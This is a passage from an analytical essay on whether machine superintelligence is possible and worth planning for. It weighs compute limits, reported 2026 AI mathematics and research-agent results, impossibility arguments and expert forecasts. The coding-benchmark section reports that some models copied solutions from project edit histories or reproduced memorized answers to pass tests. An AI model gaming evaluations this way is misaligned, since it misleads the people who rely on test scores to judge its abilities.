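Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it better. A mediocre chemist's mind running a thousand times as fast might just produce more mediocre chemistry, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence at all. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a machine that could do ten years of first-rate scientific thinking in a week would outperform any human scientist at many tasks.

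Copying may matter even more than speed. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can copy it in minutes, along with everything it has learned, and run as many copies as their hardware allows. A computer can also store a whole library without errors, while most people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

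OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). The company reportedly used 10,000 AI agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If all of them worked for the full 88 hours, their combined effort was about a hundred years of continuous work.

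However, 10,000 agents splitting a hundred years of work can get less done than one mathematician working for a hundred years, because they can duplicate one another's efforts or wait for one another's results. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and Ord explains that it makes twice as many researchers less than twice as productive. It is also unclear whether thousands of cooperating copies would be one superintelligence or something more like a company, which Bostrom's definition excludes.

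### Computing power and the laws of physics

These advantages would matter little if the brain did far more computing than any machine could. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) a computer would need to perform each second to do what the brain does. He concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, given the right software. His estimate based on what neurons and their connections appear to do ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

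A single high-end AI chip performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, one chip has about as much raw computing power as a brain. At 10^21, the upper end of the range, matching a brain would take about a million chips. Even that doesn't put the hardware permanently out of reach, so the lack of a machine with the full range of human abilities looks more like a problem of software and training than of hardware.

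Physics also limits how much computing any device can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the minimum energy per erasure is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would therefore allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

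A perfectly efficient 20-watt machine could perform about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, or seven million for each of the 10^15 operations in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If each operation needed a thousand erasures, the machine could perform 7 × 10^18 operations a second, or 7,000 times his estimate. Present chips are far less efficient. A high-end chip uses about 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is about 35 times the energy per operation that Carlsmith's figure implies for the brain.

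A 20-megawatt data center uses a million times as much power as a 20-watt human brain, so at the same temperature its limit is a million times as high. In principle, a computer could also avoid using some of the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasure by keeping information that ordinary computers erase.

Landauer's limit restricts how many bits a machine can erase with a given amount of energy, but what the machine achieves by erasing them also depends on its algorithm. Sorting a million names alphabetically takes about 500 billion comparisons if every name is compared with every other, but about 20 million with a good sorting method. A better algorithm can therefore make the same computer about 25,000 times as fast at this job. The Landauer calculation shows that a machine could do far more computing than a brain, but not that an algorithm exists that would turn that computing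 into much better scientific judgment, or that anyone could find it.

### What AI could do by late 2026

However, people have already found algorithms that match or beat the best humans at some difficult tasks. The clearest examples are in mathematics. The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and solved the last one that no AI system had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Few mathematicians could solve problems from so many specialities, though each problem has a definite answer that somebody had already worked out.

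ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing what it remembers.

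The higher score is relevant to what machines can do, because a superintelligence could be a whole system, including any memory aids its builders add. The lower score is better for comparing models, and it suggests that Astra's ability to explore depends heavily on the software around it. Neither score is superhuman, since people can solve every environment. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

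On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because one family can cover several problems and OpenAI left out minor results.

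Some of the claims have been checked more thoroughly than others. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 had a version that a computer could check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. An earlier announcement also gives good reason to wait for further checks. In November 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 had helped solve ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had actually found overlooked solutions on the internet, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025).

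The most striking result is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Wang relied on. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Independent experts had already checked it when Common Dreams called it unverified.

Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Code can pass this check and still prove the wrong statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore isolated the accepted statement of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, and the communities declared "full confidence" that it is correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann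 hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a proof of the hypothesis, has not yet accepted this one. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those rules are reasonable for awarding a prize, but the computer checks leave little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

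It is less clear how much of the achievement was due to the AI. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he doesn't yet fully understand the parts it worked out. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember this as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

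On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof, still incomplete, that he had spent nearly 12 years developing without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the draft is 900 pages long, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, it will show that a person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. Claude and Alpöge would still have been much faster, since they took about six weeks.

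These results make it hard to argue that machines can only do routine intellectual work. But they don't show that any machine greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all domains, or even in mathematics as a whole, which includes choosing good questions and explaining answers.

### Research without an answer key

In the same year, AI agents did much worse at a task that seems easier than proving the Riemann Hypothesis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade what the agent wrote. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the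 data given to a certain kind of model.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for experiments and full web access. The agents couldn't look up the original papers' findings because the papers were not public. They did all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

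The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but gave up on them after small and badly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

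The agents also had plenty of warning. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, and in fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all of the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. The study is good evidence that systems available in mid-2026 lacked research judgment, but not that machines can't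 have it.

### From checkable answers to judgment

One explanation for the difference is that mathematics has a reliable test of success. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of producing a correct proof on each attempt. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. A program like Lean can then pick out the correct proof. Without such a check, a user who picked an attempt at random would still have only a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof. Developers can also reward a model in training whenever its answer passes an automatic check. Both methods work much less well for a business strategy or a peace treaty, because nobody can quickly tell whether either is right.

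Success in fields where answers can be checked may be weak evidence of ability in other fields. Understanding AI raises the possibility of a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Even in mathematics, Claude helped produce a proof that computers can certify, but nobody has yet turned it into an explanation that mathematicians can follow. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also wrote so unclearly that the researchers asked them to rewrite their papers, and the reviewers still found the results hard to understand.

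There are two reasons to expect some of the ability to carry over. A proof checker can reject bad steps but can't suggest good ones, and there are too many possible proofs to search at random. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If the proof contains such an idea, Claude or Alpöge had to find it without a checker that could recognize a promising idea in advance. Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well enough to say how original it is, or whether Claude or Alpöge deserves the credit.

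The other reason is that AI may be able to supply some of the missing checks. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts noticed, so developers might use them to train better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewers may have been recognizing bad work or simply rejecting everything. A useful test would include good papers as well as bad ones.

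The human brain learns to judge research, strategies and people from slow and unreliable feedback, so a physical system can acquire judgment without being given the right answers. Nobody has seen a system whose judgment in such matters is far better than that of the best people, and it might be hard to recognize one. If an AI recommended a policy that every human expert thought was foolish, it could take decades to find out whether the experts were right.

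## The view that superintelligence is impossible

Critics who make the most developed arguments that superintelligence is impossible accept that the brain is a physical object, and some accept that thinking is a kind of computation. They argue that people still can't build a machine that does what the brain does, because mathematics can't describe it or because learning to imitate it would take too long. Other critics think the phrase "general intelligence" makes no sense. Most of these arguments are about AGI, but they would rule out superintelligence too, since a machine that can't match people in most cognitive tasks can't greatly exceed them in virtually all.

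### Complex systems and the limits of training data

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, however fast computers become. They reason that computers run algorithms and algorithms carry out mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. They are defending a book they first published in 2022.

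Explicit equations can capture some systems, such as a pendulum, but Landgrebe and Smith think mathematics can describe complex systems, including living things, only partially and for limited purposes. By their definition, a complex system evolves, energy constantly flows through it, its parts depend on one another and behave differently in different contexts, and even the range of states it can be in keeps changing. A person talking to a friend is complex in this sense, as is the society around them, but a mechanical watch is only complicated. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of syntax, for example, but not that any model could capture all of human cognition.

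The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one history of it for long enough gives the same average as looking across all its possible histories at once. For a quantity X that changes over time t, this means:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average of X along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. An undisturbed bottle of water is roughly ergodic, because each molecule will eventually spend as much time in each part of the bottle as any other. If someone heats or shakes the bottle, this is no longer true.

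Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player flips a fair coin, and their money is multiplied by 1.5 if they win or 0.6 if they lose. The average multiplier is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average, and about 86% of players end up with less than they started with.

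Developers train an AI model by reducing its average error on a set of examples. A low average error reliably predicts future performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep creating new situations and even a single conversation changes what the people in it want. On their view, no collection of past data can represent what comes next. For instance, a system trained on ten years of commuter traffic would have been little use in the first week of a pandemic.

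This is a real problem that AI developers know well. But the gamble is an odd example of something mathematics can't handle, since two lines of arithmetic describe it completely and show how to play it. A player who stakes only a quarter of her money each round multiplies her total by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses, so one win and one loss together gain her about 1.25%. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Their argument therefore depends on how few recurring patterns human life contains, and a lack of ergodicity doesn't settle that. For example, doctors learn to recognize appendicitis even though every patient is different.

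A machine that loses the guarantee of good performance may still perform well. People have no such guarantee either, because they too learn from a limited past and then face new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. They are also strict materialists, so they believe that one physical system already copes with open-ended situations, and they need to explain why no machine could do the same.

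### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

The brain is a physical system, so it seems that a powerful enough computer could simulate it. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that would make this true. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, though it has to be a quantum computer.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, it helps only someone who already knows the equations and the starting state, and nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10^26 interacting particles they count in a brain. They add that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of that brain and still could not predict an open environment.

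They are right about the measurements, though a useful emulation might not need so much detail. Their last point is weaker, because people can't predict an open environment either. A simulated engineer who handled surprises as well as the original would be a human-level AI, even if her forecasts were no better than anyone else's.

Even if nobody ever simulates a brain, people may still be able to build something that outperforms one, unless modelling the brain is the only way to do so. People have often produced things without a model of the biology involved. The programmers who wrote the first engines to beat chess champions didn't know how a champion's brain works. Farmers bred maize from a wild grass with tiny ears thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. Developers of large neural networks work a little like those farmers, in that they choose a training method, keep what performs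 well and can't fully explain the result.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is a huge implicit model, and that training can't find the right one because the data will always be inadequate. Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and training on limited data might never find it. The theorem also covers only a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, and they doubt that human behaviour is such a function.

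This version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger than the one about simulating brains, because it applies to any machine that has to act in the open world, whether or not it resembles a person. It also leads them to predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data.

Some evidence already counts against that prediction, at least in its general form. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most of the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games have fixed rules, unlike a negotiation or a friendship. Their view fits better with the two poor research papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. But these failures are only weak evidence that machines can never master open-ended work, because AI would also do badly at it today if it were merely harder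 and machines would master it later.

### What the coding tests show

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI's high test scores are misleading. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software and each project's own tests are used to check the results. The best systems scored nearly 80%, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected working solutions. Some models could also reproduce the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data.

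Landgrebe and Smith contrast this test with SWE-bench Pro, which its developers designed to be harder and to use code that models had not seen. When Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it that September, the leading models scored about 23%, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the harder tasks explain some of the gap, but they still take it as evidence that the models struggle with unfamiliar problems.

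But the 23% figure was more than a year old when they published it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a top score of 80.3% and estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark only five months earlier. An independent audit described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, sometimes because their tests required the exact names the original programmers had chosen.

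A score of 80.3% is suspicious if 30% of the tasks are broken. Out of every 100 tasks, a model with that score must have passed at least ten of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing memorized code from the original projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

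Even so, the broken tasks can't account for most of the improvement. If a model that scored 80.3% passed all 30 broken tasks, it still solved about 50 of the 70 sound ones, or 72%. A model that scored 23% when the test came out solved at most 23 of those 70, or 33%. Success on the sound tasks at least doubled in under a year, unless models copied many of those solutions as well. The newer scores also don't rest only on one company's word, since the Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for an earlier model, GPT-5.4.

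Landgrebe and Smith make a good case that test scores exaggerate what AI can do. In one study they mention, researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess what they were, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. They also cite evidence that some companies privately entered many versions of a model in a popular ranking and published only the best result. But they acknowledge that none of this proves their main claim. Flaws in tests of general ability don't show that machines can't have it.

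### A proof that learning takes too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take a different approach. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore have it in principle. But they claim to prove that finding the right program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time or data it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish. If a task takes 2^n steps, a chip that performs 10^15 steps a second needs about one second when n is 50 and about 40 million years when n is 100.

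They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has every advantage. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and has perfect data on which behaviours people show in which situations. Her AI doesn't have to be very human-like either. With some reasonable probability, she must find a program A, within a size limit, for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

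Here, s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the description of the situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

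The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. They are chosen so that either some efficient program within the size limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

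Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for producing human-like AI. Somebody could give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours. If it returned a program that beat chance on new strings, a perfect program would have to exist. If it kept failing, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys".

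Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it gives the puzzle's data to the fast method. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof needs one that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently, which is far more demanding. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly follow its grammar. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on Hirahara's puzzle.

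Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers have already learned. Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, changes none of the mathematics. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

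He compares the error to a familiar one about logic puzzles. Computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every puzzle in which a list of conditions must all be true at once, but a fast method does exist for puzzles where each condition involves only two statements. Showing that a general class of problems is hard doesn't show that a special case of it is hard.

A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can follow any algorithm they are given, including ones designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper to follow such algorithms, and that a machine could learn much more easily if the data included the steps they wrote down. If the data left out the secret key, no machine could predict the encrypted message, but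 no human observer could either, so failing to predict it would not make a machine less intelligent than people.

Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether a design exists that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy says only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't ruled it out.

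Even a repaired proof would not show that superintelligence is impossible, because it would be about imitating people. A superintelligence has to outperform people, but it doesn't have to behave like them. Chess engines beat people while often choosing moves that no human would consider. A machine that learned from experiments, or from proofs that a computer can check, would not be solving Dr. Ingenia's problem of imitating people.

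Only the paper's criticism of people who call AGI inevitable holds up. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a feasible way of searching, and nobody has shown that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### Is "general intelligence" incoherent?

A different objection is that superintelligence is impossible because the idea is confused. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made the best-known version of this argument in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it has buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would say that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly thinks machines will be better than people in many dimensions and will have kinds of thinking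 that don't exist in nature, but he predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people.

The claim about meaning is too strong. A decathlon has no obviously correct way to weigh a long jump against a javelin throw, so a different scoring system could produce a different winner. But an athlete who won all ten events would win under any sensible system. Bostrom's definition works the same way because it compares performance domain by domain. Kelly's point matters more for machines with uneven abilities, where people could reasonably disagree about whether strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another.

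Kelly's stronger argument is that engineers always face trade-offs. A machine built for everything will do each job worse than a machine built only for that job, just as a Swiss Army knife is a poor saw. He adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs limit what anyone can build with a given amount of money, material and energy. But superintelligence only has to beat people, who are subject to trade-offs too. A family car is a compromise between speed, comfort and luggage space, and it still beats a bicycle on all three. A machine with a million times the brain's power supply could be inefficient at many things and still outperform people at them. A general system could also include specialized programs, such as a chess engine, and still count as a single intellect.

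Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't the limit of intelligence. Machines' physical advantages over brains, such as speed, size and ease of copying, are a good part of the answer. His stronger argument is that thinking alone can't cure cancer, because cells take time to grow and experiments take time to run. These delays would limit how quickly a superintelligence could change the world, but they wouldn't prevent one from existing. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found Kelly's case unconvincing and called it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours.

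Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the argument in December 2025 when he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people think of their own intelligence as general, but that it is highly specialized and they don't notice the many things they can't do. He gave chess as one example, saying that people are bad at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, and that computers easily beat them.

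Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. By "general" he means that a system's basic design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks this is approximately true of brains and today's large AI models. He was also more impressed by human chess than LeCun was, because people had invented the game, along with science and the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

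Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being good at everything. But "given enough time, memory and data" is a large qualification. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that machines could think in principle but deny that anyone can find the right program in practice, so an appeal to unlimited resources doesn't answer them. Kelly similarly argues that two computers that can perform the same calculations in theory are not equivalent if one of them takes a thousand years.

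Superintelligence requires high performance in many domains, which a machine could achieve with one flexible method or with hundreds of specialized ones, so it doesn't require general intelligence in any deep sense. LeCun's argument even makes superintelligence look easier. If human intelligence is a collection of narrow skills that evolution happened to favour, a machine has to beat people at those skills, and people's weakness at chess suggests that some of them are not hard to beat.

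LeCun doesn't seem to think that superhuman machines are impossible. He co-wrote a paper proposing to replace AGI with a different goal, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. But he rejects the industry's main route to superintelligence. The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun* quotes him as saying that training language models on more data, with more human coaching and more tweaks, is "just never going to work". If he is right, superintelligence would still be possible, but it may take longer to arrive, and today's companies may be wasting a great deal of money.

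### How sure an impossibility argument must be

None of these arguments shows that superintelligence is impossible, but someone might still find one convincing. How confident would they have to be to justify ignoring the subject?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to work this out. They were writing about scientific reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion, or at zero. Sempere's correction for possible mistakes in an argument, which lowers very high estimates, raises very low ones like these. Ord and colleagues write it as a formula:

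P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here, let X be the claim that superintelligence is practically possible, and let A be the claim that a particular impossibility argument is sound. If the argument is sound, superintelligence is impossible, so P(X | A) is 0 and so is the first term of the sum. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance that superintelligence is possible at 60% if it weren't. They should still think there is a 6% chance that superintelligence is possible, since 0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

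To get the chance below one in a thousand, the same person would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the argument is sound. Few arguments deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. A standard search program in Java contained an error that nobody noticed for nine years.

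Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, the theory is the mathematics of computational difficulty, which is well established, and Guerzhoy doesn't dispute Hirahara's result. He objects to the model, which treats human behaviour as if it could be any data at all. Someone who gave the theory a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 50% and the calculations 95% would be about 47% sure of the whole argument. If, as before, superintelligence has a 60% chance of being possible when the argument fails, its overall chance of being possible is 32%. Even 50% seems too high for the model, given the ImageNet example.

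Several arguments can make a stronger case than one. If two independent arguments each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both were flawed would be 1%, and the chance that superintelligence is possible would fall to 0.6%. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument and the proof by van Rooij and colleagues are not independent, because both assume that a machine would have to acquire its abilities from samples of human behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments fail.

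This method doesn't require people to take every strange idea seriously, even though any argument could contain a mistake. The case against perpetual-motion machines has survived about two centuries of experiments, and even if it were mistaken, there would be no particular reason to expect that anyone could build one. Both numbers in the second half of the sum are therefore tiny. The arguments that superintelligence is impossible are new and disputed, and if they fail, the brain is a reason to think that at least human-level intelligence is possible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by describing a disaster so enormous that even a tiny probability of it appears to matter. Its answer is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

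The 6% in the example is only the chance that superintelligence is possible. The chance that somebody will build it within a given period is lower. If the same person thought that people had a one in three chance of building it within fifty years, assuming it is possible, she should put the overall chance that they will build it in that time at 2%.

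## The view that it is possible but not worth planning for

Some people accept that superintelligence is possible but decline to plan for it. They give five main reasons: it is too far away, nobody can foresee its effects, ordinary institutions will cope with it, planning for it distracts from the harm AI already does, and nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

### Too far away to work on

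Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and later led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument that the danger is too distant to work on. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonize Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then become a deadly problem, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

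According to Fortune (2016), Ng told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the question, as long as he didn't have to join one.

He had reasonable evidence at the time. Baidu's translation systems had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Today's models still learn from far more text than any person reads, but they no longer translate far worse than people.

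The comparison with Mars also has problems that don't depend on recent progress. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and the colonists could track its population, so they would have decades of warning, but nobody knows how much warning there would be before superintelligence. Also, nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, whereas many of the largest AI organizations are trying to build human-level AI within ten years. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compared AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

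Ng now puts less weight on how far off superintelligence is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science". She adds that in 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was roughly one in 10 million.

That is an extremely confident estimate. Suppose there were only one chance in a thousand that Ng's reasons were wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if they were. The overall risk would be at least one in 100,000, a hundred times his figure. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with his answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, where he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come.

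The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to support the argument from distance with a survey. In 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41% of those asked. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon, and *MIT Technology Review* published his findings under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

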